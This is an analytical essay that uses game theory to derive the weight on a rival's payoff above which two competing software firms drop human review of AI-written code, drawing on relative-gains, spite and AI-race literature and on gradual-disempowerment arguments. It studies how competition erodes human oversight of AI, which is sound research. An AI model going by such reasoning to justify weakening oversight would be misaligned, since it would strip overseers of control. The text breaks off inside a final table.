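# When concern for relative standing makes cutting human oversight of AI pay: finding the tipping weight and testing it

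## The question and the concepts it needs

Two software companies, A and B, sell competing products. Both use AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction) to write code, and both pay engineers to review that code before it reaches customers. The review is slow and expensive, but unreviewed code breaks more often, and each company has calculated that the repairs, refunds and lost customers would cost it more than the review does. Why might either company stop reviewing code if it would lose money by doing so?

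A might stop because it cares how it does compared with B. Without the review A would release new features sooner and win over some of B's customers, and B might lose more by this than A does. A would finish the year poorer but further ahead. If B reasons the same way, both drop the review, neither gets ahead, and both are poorer. Whether this happens depends on how heavily each company weighs the other's results against its own. At some level of concern the review stops being worth keeping, and fairly simple game theory is enough to calculate that level. Measuring a real company's concern is harder. (A company "cares" about its rival only in the sense that the people running it choose as if the rival's results mattered to them, for whatever reason.)

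### Delegation and oversight

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system work, or a decision, that a person would otherwise handle. It comes in degrees. *Delegation and Oversight* (2026) models a user who chooses how much of a task to hand over, up to the product's ceiling on autonomy. A and B have delegated the writing of code but kept the decision to release it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people "monitor, validate, intervene in, or override" what an automated system does. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. At A and B, oversight means that an engineer reads a change and can refuse it. Cutting oversight means letting AI systems act with less human review or approval than before. For example, A might go from reading every change to reading one in ten, or none.

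Having an engineer review changes does not guarantee effective oversight. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to what they approve, and they review evidence that long use of automation erodes the skills a reviewer needs. If A's engineers already approve most changes with little scrutiny, the review catches little and A loses little by ending it. A company whose review has weakened in this way could therefore be easier to tip into dropping it than its official procedures would suggest.

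### Payoffs, strategies and the wasteful race

A's absolute payoff is its own gain or loss. Its relative payoff is how it does compared with B, most simply A's payoff minus B's. In an invented example, each company earns $10 million a year while both keep the review. A company that drops the review loses $1 million, after counting the wages it saves and the business it gains, and costs its rival $3 million.

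| What the companies do | A's absolute payoff ($m) | B's absolute payoff ($m) | A's utility if it gives B's payoff half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the review | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| A cuts, B keeps | 9 | 7 | 5.5 |
| A keeps, B cuts | 7 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Both cut | 6 | 6 | 3 |

The last column comes from a formula that combines the two concerns:

U = π(own) − λ·π(rival)

Here π is a competitor's absolute payoff, and the relative weight λ is how much it counts a rival's payoff against its own. A competitor with a weight of 0 cares only about its own payoff, and one with a weight of 1 cares only about the gap between the two. At the weight of 0.5 in the table, each dollar B earns is as bad for A as losing fifty cents.

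A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever the others choose. In absolute terms, keeping the review is dominant for A, because A gets 10 instead of 9 if B keeps its review and 7 instead of 6 if B cuts it. With a relative weight of one half, cutting becomes dominant even though the dollar payoffs are unchanged. It gives A 5.5 instead of 5 if B keeps, and 3 instead of 2.5 if B cuts. The tipping weight, written λ*, is the relative weight above which cutting oversight is dominant. In this example it must lie between 0 and one half.

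*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) gives the standard definition of a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. If A and B care only about money, the equilibrium is for both to keep the review. If both give half weight to the other's payoff, the equilibrium is for both to cut it. Some games have more than one equilibrium. In the race game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), if players can only be always safe or always unsafe, everyone being safe and everyone being unsafe are both equilibria when the maximum risk of a setback is between about 52% and 92%. Below that range only the unsafe equilibrium exists, and above it only the safe one.

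In a prisoner's dilemma each player has a dominant strategy, and when all of them follow it they all do worse than if none had. The half-weight game between A and B is a prisoner's dilemma in which both cut oversight and each gets a utility of 3, when both could have had 5. The term can apply even to companies that are not simply pursuing their own profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry points out that the puzzle does not depend on selfishness. People who rationally pursue goals of any kind can all achieve less of them than if they had not acted rationally.

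A wasteful race is an outcome in which all cut oversight, relative positions are unchanged and everyone's absolute payoff is lower. When A and B both cut, the gap between them is zero, as it was before, and each is $4 million worse off. A wasteful race usually comes with a prisoner's dilemma, but not when the relative weight is 1. A and B would still both cut and lose $8 million between them, but neither would regret it, because they care only about the gap, which is still zero.

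### Where the idea comes from

The formula has its closest ancestor in international relations. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, was answering scholars who held that international institutions could help states cooperate despite the lack of a world government. His reply was that such a world also makes states watch each other's gains, since a partner that grows stronger today may be a threat later. A state may therefore turn down an agreement that would leave it better off, if its partner would gain more. He put this into a utility function, which in simplified notation reads

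U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is the partner's, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies. In an amended prisoner's dilemma of the same year he added this term to the usual payoffs. With a large enough k, or a wide enough gap in the partner's favour, a state no longer prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and there is no bargain left to protect.

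Dividing Grieco's expression by 1 + k, a step he does not take himself, leaves every preference unchanged and gives V − λW, where the relative weight λ is k/(1 + k). When k is 1, λ is 1/2, the half weight in the table above. λ approaches 1 as k grows but never reaches it.

Lieshout (1992) criticized the function early, in *Neo-institutional realism*, using the example of a state that expects 25 units from an agreement while its partner expects 60. Under Grieco's verbal rule, the state refuses because its partner gains more. With k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts. Lieshout counted this discrepancy as a defect, but it could equally be the formula's most useful feature, since the verbal rule describes a state that cares only about the gap, and most competitors presumably care about it less than that. His other complaint, that Grieco left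 out the status quo, is harder to answer. A state may accept an ally's larger gain if the alternative is destruction by a common enemy, so payoffs mean little until one says what happens without the agreement. For A and B, the benchmark is both keeping the review.

Grieco also started from a different game, the prisoner's dilemma, in which each state already gains by defecting and concern about the gap makes a bad situation worse. A and B have no dilemma until relative concern creates one. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found relative concern much less consequential in games like theirs, and less still with more than two competitors. Grieco contested Snidal's assumptions in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). A tipping weight specifies how strong the concern would have to be to create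 a dilemma, which "much less consequential" leaves open.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) brought the idea to AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI includes "enmity", a measure of how much worse a team finds a rival's success than its own. Such rivalry is more familiar among states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states without a central authority above them seek to preserve their relative power, and that AI will increase what they stand to gain or lose.

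The worry about oversight in particular comes mainly from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden AI takeover. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour, both kinds of influence weaken, and a loss in one area spreads to others. For instance, companies that grow rich on AI can use the money to shape policy and public opinion. Competition drives the process. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand control to AI, perhaps so far that they become uncompetitive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the same process as a gradual build-up of local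 and often rational decisions to delegate.

Kulveit and colleagues base this forecast on incentives, and their argument does not need anyone to care about relative standing, because the company that cuts oversight makes more money. A and B would lose money by cutting it. If concern for relative standing can still lead them to do so, the pressure affects more companies than the original argument supposed, including those that earn more by keeping people involved. If that would take an implausibly strong concern, those companies are fairly safe from this particular pressure, at least until cutting oversight becomes more profitable than keeping it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the research priorities in the 2025 argument include finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and that gradual disempowerment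 still lacks a formal framework. The tipping weight is much narrower than such a threshold, since it concerns one decision by one set of competitors.

### Safety in development and oversight in use

Most published models of AI races are about how carefully or how fast competitors build AI, not whether they cut human oversight. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team picks a level of safety precautions while trying to finish first. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between racing to superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. The decision in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is when to deploy. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose each round between safe development, which moves them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half.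 The recent work that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) surveys is also about pace, safety investment and the price of computing power.

A few models deal with AI already in use, but they leave out competition between deployers. Hila shows how individual users who each sensibly stop checking AI output can end up in a prisoner's dilemma that lowers everyone's standards of knowledge, but these users aren't trying to beat one another. *Delegation and Oversight* has a provider, a user and an AI, but no rival provider. None of these models contains a tipping weight for competitors deciding how closely to supervise AI systems they have deployed. The derivation below is new, though its utility function comes from the relative-gains literature.

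Race models can still inform it, provided several assumptions hold.

- **The cut has to hurt the rival.** In a race to be first this is automatic, since one side's win is the other's loss. Armstrong and colleagues say their model can extend to other competitions, especially technological ones with a large advantage to finishing first. Dropping code review may bring no such advantage. If B's customers would never leave, A's cut costs B nothing, and no amount of relative concern makes it worthwhile.
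- **The choice has to be hard to undo.** A race ends, but A can bring its reviewers back next month, and B can wait to see what A does. A result from a one-off race carries over most easily where rivals cannot react in time or where a company cannot rebuild its review. The loss of reviewing skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe makes the second condition more plausible than it sounds.
- **The damage has to fall in the same places.** A disaster in the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues ruins everyone. A bad software release mostly hurts the company that shipped it and its customers. The calculation therefore has to keep a company's own cost apart from harm that all competitors share.
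- **Rivalry has to mean the same thing.** Enmity attaches to the event of another team's success. The relative weight applies to every dollar the rival gains or loses, so a value of one cannot simply stand in for a value of the other.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI races are prisoner's dilemmas. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is the dominant strategy. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, some settings produce a race and others an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. Choices about oversight can also take either form. The distinction matters for policy because reassuring each side about the other's intentions can help both hold back in an assurance game, but has no effect when racing is the dominant strategy.

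### The order of the calculation

1. Find the tipping weight for two identical competitors who each choose once, using the cost of the cut to the company that makes it and the loss it inflicts on the rival.
2. See how the answer changes with other ways of writing relative concern, and with oversight as a matter of degree.
3. Add harm that falls equally on every competitor.
4. Bring in more competitors, and vary what they know about each other.
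5. Let the choice repeat, let the weights differ, and let each side doubt what the other will do.
6. Ask why a competitor cares about its standing. Robert Powell argued, as *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* recounts, that the degree of concern depends on the security environment and so needs explaining. If he is right, a weight observed in one market may not hold in another.
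7. Measure the weight.
8. Put figures to one case, the human review of AI-written code.
9. Work out which policies or agreements would raise the tipping weight, or lower the concern that has to exceed it.

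## Calculating the tipping weight for two competitors

A and B are identical companies, and each decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to keep its code review. A company that drops its review still loses $1 million itself, and the only change from the earlier example is that it costs its rival $4 million instead of $3 million. The last three columns show A's utility, U = π(own) − λ·π(rival), at three values of the relative weight λ.

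| What the companies do | A's payoff ($m) | B's payoff ($m) | A's utility, λ = 0.1 | A's utility, λ = 0.25 | A's utility, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the review | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7.5 | 5 |
| A cuts, B keeps | 9 | 6 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 6 |
| A keeps, B cuts | 6 | 9 | 5.1 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| Both cut | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |

Whatever B does, A does better to keep its review at a weight of 0.1 and to cut it at 0.5. At 0.25 A is indifferent, so that is the tipping weight.

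### Deriving the ratio

Let c be the own cost, the net loss to the company that cuts oversight, and let d be the rival loss, the resulting loss to the other company. Neither includes harm that falls equally on every competitor. That harm changes the answer and is added in a later step.

When A cuts, its own payoff changes by −c and B's by −d. A's utility subtracts λ times B's payoff, so a fall of d in B's payoff adds λd to it:

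change in U = λd − c

The cut pays when λd is greater than c, which means when λ is greater than c/d. So

λ* = c/d

With c at 1 and d at 4, this gives 0.25. In the earlier example, where d was 3, it gives one third.

The tipping weight, λ*, is A's loss divided by B's. The cut costs A 25 cents for every dollar that B loses, so it appeals to A only if a dollar off B's results is worth more than 25 cents to A. Blockchain designers use the inverse of this ratio. George (2023), in *An analysis of griefs and griefing factors*, studies a measure that Buterin introduced for attacks on blockchain systems, the harm to the victim divided by the cost to the attacker. If Alice gives up $1 to stop Bob receiving $2, her griefing factor is 2. A's cut has a griefing factor of 4, so the tipping weight is 1/4. Designers try to keep the factor small, so that an attacker would need a large outside reward to make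 an attack worthwhile. Both the griefing factor and λ* can be calculated from the payoffs alone, without knowing what the attacker or A wants. George also works out how the equilibria of a game shift as players become more willing to harm each other at their own expense, and his paper is the closest published work to this calculation.

The formula does not include the $10 million that each company starts with. The scale of the business does not affect the result either, because multiplying both c and d by a hundred does not change their ratio. Anyone estimating a tipping weight therefore needs to know what the cut would change, but not how rich the competitors are.

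If both companies cut, each loses c through its own decision and d through its rival's, so the race costs each side c + d, or $5 million. These losses add up even though much of what B loses is business that A wins. Suppose A's cut costs it $5 million in repairs, refunds and the like, net of the wages it saves, and brings in $4 million of business, all from B. Then c is $1 million and d is $4 million. When both cut, each takes $4 million of business from the other, so the gains cancel and each loses $5 million.

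The loss in utility is (1 − λ)(c + d), because each company takes some satisfaction in the other's losses. At a weight of 0.5, the loss is 2.5, the difference between 5 and 2.5 in the last column of the table. The loss is above zero for every weight below 1, so A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma at any weight between 0.25 and 1.

The cost of a race does not determine how easily it starts. If c were 2 and d were 3, the race would still cost each company $5 million, but it would start only if the relative weight were more than two thirds.

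The tipping weight can be sensitive to small forecasting errors, because c is often a small difference between two larger amounts. If A's cut won $4.5 million of business from B instead of the forecast $4 million, a difference of one eighth, and the bill stayed at $5 million, c would fall to 0.5 and d would rise to 4.5. The tipping weight would drop by more than half, from 0.25 to 0.11.

### When a tipping weight exists

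If c is zero or less, A loses no money by cutting oversight and doesn't need to care about B to do it. (At exactly zero, A is indifferent, and the slightest concern for relative standing is enough to make it cut.) Kulveit and colleagues have such companies in mind when they expect competition to push out human oversight. Persuading A to care less about B would not change its decision. The companies may still regret the outcome. If each gains $1 million by cutting and costs the other $4 million, both finish $3 million poorer, which is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma in money. If the gain were larger than the harm, both would finish richer, and the only waste would be any damage they share.

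When c lies between zero and d, there is a tipping weight between 0 and 1. Cutting oversight above that weight fits a definition of spite that goes back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, quotes it from a 2003 paper by Morgan and Steiglitz as "the willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more". The word "more" corresponds to the condition that d exceeds c. Snidal's view that relative concern matters much less in games like this one holds only up to the tipping weight. A's choice at a weight of 0.2 is the same as with no relative concern, but a weight of 0.3 reverses it.

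If c is at least d, A loses at least as much as B, so the cut does not improve A's position relative to B. Even a company that cared only about the gap between them would have no reason to make the cut. A would make it only if its weight were above 1, meaning it would give up more than a dollar to take a dollar from B.

Comparing the bill with the business won shows roughly which of these situations a company is in. If A can win $4 million from B by cutting, then cutting is worthwhile even without relative concern when the bill is below $4 million, worthwhile only with enough relative concern when the bill is between $4 million and $8 million, and never worthwhile at a weight below 1 when the bill is higher than that. This assumes that all the new business comes from B and is worth the same to both companies. Business that A wins from outside the market lowers c without raising d.

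A cut could also help the rival. Suppose A would gain $1 million on balance by ending its review, but the resulting bugs would drive some customers to B, which would gain $3 million. Concern for relative standing then favours oversight, and at any weight above one third A keeps a review it would otherwise drop.

### Checking both of the rival's choices

The derivation assumed that A's cut has the same effects whatever B does, which is true in the table. If B keeps its review, A's cut takes A from 10 to 9 and B from 10 to 6. If B cuts its review, A's cut takes A from 6 to 5 and B from 9 to 5. In both cases, A loses 1 and B loses 4.

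In practice, the effects of the two companies' cuts may interact. Customers who leave one unreliable supplier and find the other just as bad may stop buying this kind of software, so that each company ends up with 3 instead of 5 when both cut. Once B has cut, A loses 3 by cutting and B loses 6, a ratio of 0.5. The ratio when B keeps its review is still 0.25. With a weight of 0.4, A would cut if B kept its review but not if B cut, so cutting would not be dominant. The tipping weight is the larger of the two ratios, here 0.5. A separate analysis is needed for games in which A's best choice depends on B's.

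Some published thresholds need only half of this check because they were calculated for a different purpose. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) calculate how much weight players must put on each other's payoffs for cooperation to hold in a prisoner's dilemma. Their players value the logarithm of each payoff. The threshold comes only from comparing cooperation with defection when the other player cooperates, which is enough to show when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

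If we apply the same comparison to A and B, using money instead of logarithms, we get 0.25 in both versions of the example. This is correct in that two companies that both keep their reviews will not continue to do so at weights above 0.25. But in the version where customers stop buying, a company with a weight of 0.4 would keep its review after its rival had cut its own, and we cannot tell this from the comparison.

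### The same weight in other notations

Writers on relative concern use several formulas, sometimes with the same letter for different quantities, so a number from one study can be wrong in another's formula. One common version starts with a competitor's own payoff and adds its concern with the gap on top:

U = π + β(π − π(rival))

This is Grieco's function with β in place of his k, so λ = β/(1 + β). A cut changes A's own payoff by −c and improves the gap by d − c, so A prefers to cut when β is greater than c/(d − c). For A and B, this threshold is one third, which is equivalent to a λ of one quarter.

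Another version takes a weighted average of the own payoff and the gap:

U = (1 − λ)π + λ(π − π(rival))

Here the two λπ terms cancel, which leaves π − λ·π(rival), the formula in use so far. The weight needs no conversion.

A third formula looks almost the same as this average and means something else. In Klumpp and Mialon (2013), *On Hatred*, two economists model conflicts in which a player wants the opponent to do badly. They average the player's own payoff with the negative of the opponent's payoff, where the previous version used the gap. With h for their weight, which they also write as λ, the formula is

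U = (1 − h)π − h·π(rival)

Dividing by 1 − h gives λ = h/(1 − h). A player that cares only about the gap has h = 0.5, which corresponds to λ = 1. At h = 1 the player puts no value on its own payoff, which no finite λ can represent. Mistaking h = 0.5 for the half weight in the table above would understate the player's concern by half.

| Utility | To convert to λ | Tipping value | For A and B | Pure concern with the gap |
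|---|---|---|---|---|
| π − λ·π(rival) | no change | c/d | 0.25 | 1 |
| (1 − λ)π + λ(π − π(rival)) | no change | c/d | 0.25 | 1 |
| π + β(π − π(rival)) | β/(1 + β) | c/(d − c) | 0.33 | never quite reached |
| (1 − h)π − h·π(rival) | h/(1 − h) | c/(c + d) | 0.20 | 0.5 |

The same letter can stand for different weights. Morgan and Steiglitz's "degree of spite", which Karev writes as β, multiplies the opponent's payoff directly, so it is the λ in the first row, not the β in the third.

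The same algebra applies to altruism. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) look for the smallest share of everyone's combined payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the best collective outcome an equilibrium. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses c and gives each other player b. With two players, the required share is c/(b − c). This is the tipping value of β with the benefit b in place of d, the harm a company does to its competitor when it gives up c to cut its review. Apt and Schäfer also show how to convert between four ways of writing altruism, and one of their conversions has the same form as β/(1 + β).

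Survey data show how much the notation can colour a finding. Lehmann (2001), in *The impact of altruism and envy on competitive behavior and satisfaction*, asked 199 people at a shopping mall to imagine managing one of two competing stores. They rated, from 0 to 100, how satisfied they would be with eight combinations of the two stores' sales, in millions of dollars. He fitted one equation to the average ratings and wrote it in three ways, leaving aside the constant:

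- 3.03 × own sales − 2.70 × the other store's sales
- 0.33 × own sales + 2.70 × the gap
- 0.17 × combined sales + 2.87 × the gap

The top line suggests that people want high sales for themselves and low sales for the other store, while the bottom one suggests that they hardly care how much anyone sells as long as they sell more than the other store. Lehmann points out that the equations are algebraically equivalent, and all three convert to a λ of about 0.89.

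The corresponding β is about 8.2, and it is far less stable than λ. If the figure for own sales had been 3.50 instead of 3.03, a difference well within its margin of error, λ would have been 0.77 and β only 3.4. When relative concern is strong, β magnifies small errors, which is a reason to report λ. Neither number measures what a real manager would give up to hurt a competitor, since these people were rating imagined results and gave up nothing.

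### Setting the weight to zero

If rivalry makes competitors cut their safeguards, they should cut less, or not at all, without it. A quick first check on any published model is therefore to set the weight on the rival to zero and see whether they do. In the example, a weight of zero means that A's cut only loses it $1 million, so A keeps its review and the example passes. If c were −1, A would cut anyway and the example would fail. Passing shows that relative concern matters in the model, but not whether any real competitor has enough of it.

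Klumpp and Mialon pass. They calculate the penalty that would deter a hateful player from harming an opponent as the player's own gain from the act plus h/(1 − h) times the harm it does. When h is zero, the penalty only has to cancel the gain. They do not calculate a tipping weight, but one follows from their formula. A's gain from cutting oversight is −$1 million and the harm is $4 million, so the required penalty in millions of dollars is 4λ − 1, where λ = h/(1 − h). The penalty is zero at the tipping weight, λ = 0.25, and below that A needs no deterring.

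Sometimes the check gives a partial answer. Klumpp and Mialon also model a contest for a prize in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. In their solution for two sides with equal costs, each spends a quarter of the prize's value if neither hates the other, and three eighths if both have an h of one third (equivalent to a λ of 0.5). Hatred raises spending by half, but most of the spending would happen without it.

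The check matters most for a model of AI competition that seems to have the right ingredients. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are mainly concerned with an economy in which AI can do far more work than people can afford to verify. In a short passage on geopolitics, they describe the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma between two economies with the utility function

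U = m(own) − ψ·m(rival)

where m is the capability of an economy's AI and ψ is a "rivalry coefficient" greater than zero. They argue that because ψ is above zero, an economy that pauses to improve safety loses relative security if its opponent carries on, so competition drives both towards the lowest workable level of alignment. Elsewhere in the paper they use the same condition to explain why AI labs would trade alignment for capability.

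Suppose both economies have a capability of 10, and a pause takes one of them down to 9 while the other stays at 10. If ψ is 1, the pausing economy's utility falls from 0 to −1. If ψ is 0.5, it falls from 5 to 4. If ψ is 0, meaning no rivalry, it falls from 10 to 9. The loss is the same each time because ψ multiplies only the rival's capability, which the pause does not change. The function puts no value on safety, so anything that slows capability counts as a loss. Rivalry therefore does not cause the racing in this model, and an economy with no rival would race just as hard.

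In the notation used for A and B, racing here has a negative own cost and a rival loss of zero. ψ would affect the decision only if the model included a value for safety, so that racing had a positive own cost, and if one side's racing also reduced the other side's payoff, for instance by taking its markets. With only a value for safety, each economy would weigh its own safety against its own capability, and ψ would still drop out.

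The coefficient does affect how the two economies rank joint outcomes. If both pause, each loses one unit of utility from its own lost capability and gains ψ from its rival's equal loss, so its utility changes by ψ − 1. Both therefore prefer a joint pause to a joint race only if ψ is above 1, meaning each minds the other's capability more than it values its own. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only under this much stronger condition.

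The main argument that Catalini and colleagues make about companies does not use the rivalry coefficient, so none of this affects it. In their model, a company spends less on checking its AI agents when it has to pay for a smaller share of the resulting damage. When that share is very small, cutting verification makes the company money, even if it doesn't care how its rivals are doing.

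## Choosing how to model relative concern and the oversight decision

The formula U = π − λ·π(rival) treats every dollar of the gap alike, so a dollar that turns a tie into a lead is worth as much to A as one that slightly narrows a large deficit. Real managers may not feel that way. Some dread falling behind but care little about being ahead, and others care only about coming first. The model also limits A to keeping its review or dropping it entirely, although A could instead skip the review for one change in five.

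Changing either assumption can remove the tipping weight, even if the dollar payoffs stay the same. Each company gets $10 million if both keep the review and $5 million if both cut it. If only one cuts it, that company gets $9 million and its rival gets $6 million.

### Falling behind and being ahead

Suppose A minds being behind B but gets nothing from being ahead:

U = π − χ·max(0, π(rival) − π)

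The max term is the size of A's deficit, or zero if it has none, and χ is the weight A puts on it. If B keeps its review, A has no deficit. Cutting would lower A's payoff from 10 to 9 and give it a lead it doesn't value, so A keeps its review however large χ is. If B cuts and A keeps its review, A falls 3 behind and gets a utility of 6 − 3χ. Cutting would give it 5, so A also cuts when χ is above 1/3.

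When χ is above 1/3, A and B are in an assurance game, and whether both keep the review or both cut it depends on what each expects the other to do. No value of χ makes cutting dominant. A company of this kind may cut the review if its rival does, but it never cuts first.

*A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) proposes a utility function with one weight for being behind and another for being ahead. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if doing so costs the rival at least (1 + α)/α dollars, where α is the weight on being behind. A's cut costs B four dollars for each dollar A loses, and (1 + α)/α equals 4 when α is 1/3, the same threshold as before. Being ahead also lowers a player's utility, though no more than being behind does, and this would make A even less willing to cut first.

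Fehr and Schmidt believe that some people enjoy being ahead, but they leave them out because such people have almost no effect on the equilibrium of the experiments they study. For oversight the omission would matter a great deal. Suppose A enjoys a lead and doesn't mind a deficit:

U = π + p·max(0, π − π(rival))

If B keeps its review, cutting gives A 9 + 3p instead of 10, so A cuts when p is above 1/3. If B has already cut, cutting would only bring A level, which is worth nothing to it, so A keeps its review and gets 6 instead of 5. When p is above 1/3, exactly one company therefore cuts in equilibrium. Together they lose $5 million, instead of the $10 million they would lose if both cut. One company does get ahead, so this isn't a wasteful race. With p at 0.5, the company that cuts has a utility of 10.5, compared with 10 if both kept their reviews.

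Two identical companies deciding at the same moment have no obvious way to settle which one will cut the review. The game also has an equilibrium in which each company randomizes its choice. When p is 0.5, each cuts the review with probability 1/3, so both keep it with probability 4/9 and both cut it with probability 1/9.

A company can care both about being ahead and about being behind, to different degrees. Its weight on being ahead determines whether it cuts oversight first, and its weight on being behind determines whether it follows a rival that has cut.

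| Weight on being behind | Weight on being ahead | What A and B do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Below 1/3 | Both keep the review |
| Above 1/3 | Below 1/3 | Both keep it or both cut it (assurance game) |
| Below 1/3 | Above 1/3 | One cuts and the other keeps |
| Above 1/3 | Above 1/3 | Both cut |

Cutting is dominant only in the last row. The formula with λ is the special case in which the two weights are equal, and a common weight of 1/3 converts to a λ of 1/4. If the weights differ, A will cut whatever B does only if the smaller one passes the threshold. Observing a company follow a rival's cut therefore provides information about only one of its weights.

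No published model contains these thresholds for oversight, but the pattern behind them is well known. *Comparison-concave utility and following behaviour in social and economic settings* (Clark and Oswald, 1998) models a person who chooses how much to do of something costly and gains status from doing more of it than others do. The person's response when others do more depends on the curvature of the status term. If the term is concave, so that extra status matters less the more one has, a person whom others overtake has more to gain from catching up and follows them. If it is linear, the person ignores what others do, and if it is convex, the person does less when others do more. A penalty for being behind is concave, since it is steep below zero and flat above it, while a pleasure in being ahead is convex and the λ formula is linear. Clark and Oswald use smooth curves and compare actions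 instead of payoffs, but A and B behave as their result would suggest. *Pride and Diversity in Social Economies* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion about consumption, where envy leads to conformism and pride to diversity.

The right form depends on how real competitors feel about being behind or ahead. Fehr and Schmidt describe a 1989 experiment by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, whose subjects ranked ways of dividing money between themselves and another person. They strongly disliked getting less than the other person, and many also disliked getting more, though not as much. If the people who run A and B felt the same way, the assurance game would be the right model and the tipping weight of 0.25 would be misleading. But dividing money with one other person is very different from competing for customers, where getting ahead is much of the point.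 Hopkins (2021), in *Cardinal Sins?*, calls preferences "rivalrous" when people dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead, and notes that experiments find a range of preferences in the same group of subjects. The λ formula assumes that preferences are rivalrous and that the dislike of being behind is as strong as the enjoyment of being ahead, which needs evidence in each case.

### Rank and ratio

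Some rewards depend only on who comes first. A large customer might give next year's contract to whichever company had the better year. Suppose the contract is worth w million dollars to the winner, and the companies split it if they tie. If B keeps its review, cutting changes A's payoff from 10 + w/2 to 9 + w. If B cuts, cutting changes A's payoff from 6 to 5 + w/2. In both cases A gives up 1 to gain w/2, so cutting is dominant when w is above 2, or above 2c in general.

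This threshold is an amount of money, and it does not depend on B's loss as long as that loss is larger than A's. A cut that costs B $1.1 million and puts A $100,000 ahead becomes worthwhile at the same bonus as one that costs B $8 million. Under the λ formula, the tipping weights for those two cuts would be 0.91 and 0.125.

The size of the lead matters again if A can't be sure of finishing first. Suppose luck can move the gap by up to $10 million in either direction, with every amount equally likely. A lead of $3 million then raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 65%, so the cut gains A only 0.15w, and w has to be above 6.7 to justify it. A larger lead would raise that chance further. As long as the gap stays within the range of luck, the bonus works like the weight β on the gap in the earlier comparison of notations, with β equal to w/20, and the threshold for β is again 1/3. In an unpredictable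 market, a company competing for first place may therefore behave much like one that cares about every dollar of the gap.

Modeling status as distance from others rather than rank can reverse the predicted effect of inequality on status spending. *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, by Hopkins and Kornienko, defines status as a person's rank in the consumption of a visible good and finds that in equilibrium everyone spends more on that good than is efficient. In a later paper, Hopkins notes that in models of this kind, spending on status generally falls as incomes become more unequal. He finds that greater inequality can make most people spend more when they care about their distance from others and have rivalrous preferences.

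A company might also watch a ratio, as managers do when they follow market share. Suppose A's utility is its own payoff plus r times the ratio of its payoff to B's. If B keeps its review, cutting raises the ratio from 1 to 1.5 and increases A's utility when r is above 2. If B cuts, cutting raises the ratio from 0.67 to 1 and increases A's utility only when r is above 3. Between 2 and 3, one company cuts and the other doesn't, which agrees with Clark and Oswald's finding that a straight-line concern with ratios makes people do the opposite of others. The $10 million each company starts with also matters here, although it dropped out of the λ formula. If each started with $100 million and the cut had the same effects in dollars, the two thresholds would be 32 and 33, because a few million would barely change the ratio.

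### Cutting oversight by degrees

Now suppose that, in the λ formula, A chooses what share a of its review to drop, from 0 (engineers read every change) to 1 (they read none). The cut costs A (k/2)a² and costs B d·a. A's cost rises with the square of the cut because A would first stop reviewing the changes where review finds least, and each further cut would remove more useful review. With k at 2 and d at 4, dropping the whole review costs A $1 million and B $4 million, as before.

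A's utility changes by

λda − (k/2)a²

A little more cutting adds λd through B's loss and takes away ka through A's own. A should keep cutting until the two are equal, which happens at

a = λd/k

B's decision does not appear in this expression, so A's choice is dominant: it is best for A whatever B does. At a relative weight of 0.1, the best cut is 0.2, which means A stops reading one change in five. This costs A $40,000 and B $800,000. B does the same, so each company ends at 10 − 0.04 − 0.8 = $9.16 million.

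With the all-or-nothing choice, a weight of 0.1 was harmless. Here there is no tipping weight, because every weight above zero leads to some cutting and some waste. The ceiling is λ = k/d, where the whole review is gone and a higher weight leads to no further cutting. For A and B the ceiling is 0.5.

| λ | Share of review dropped | Each ends with, if it can cut by degrees ($m) | Each ends with, if it must keep or drop it all ($m) |
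|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 9.59 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 9.16 | 10 |
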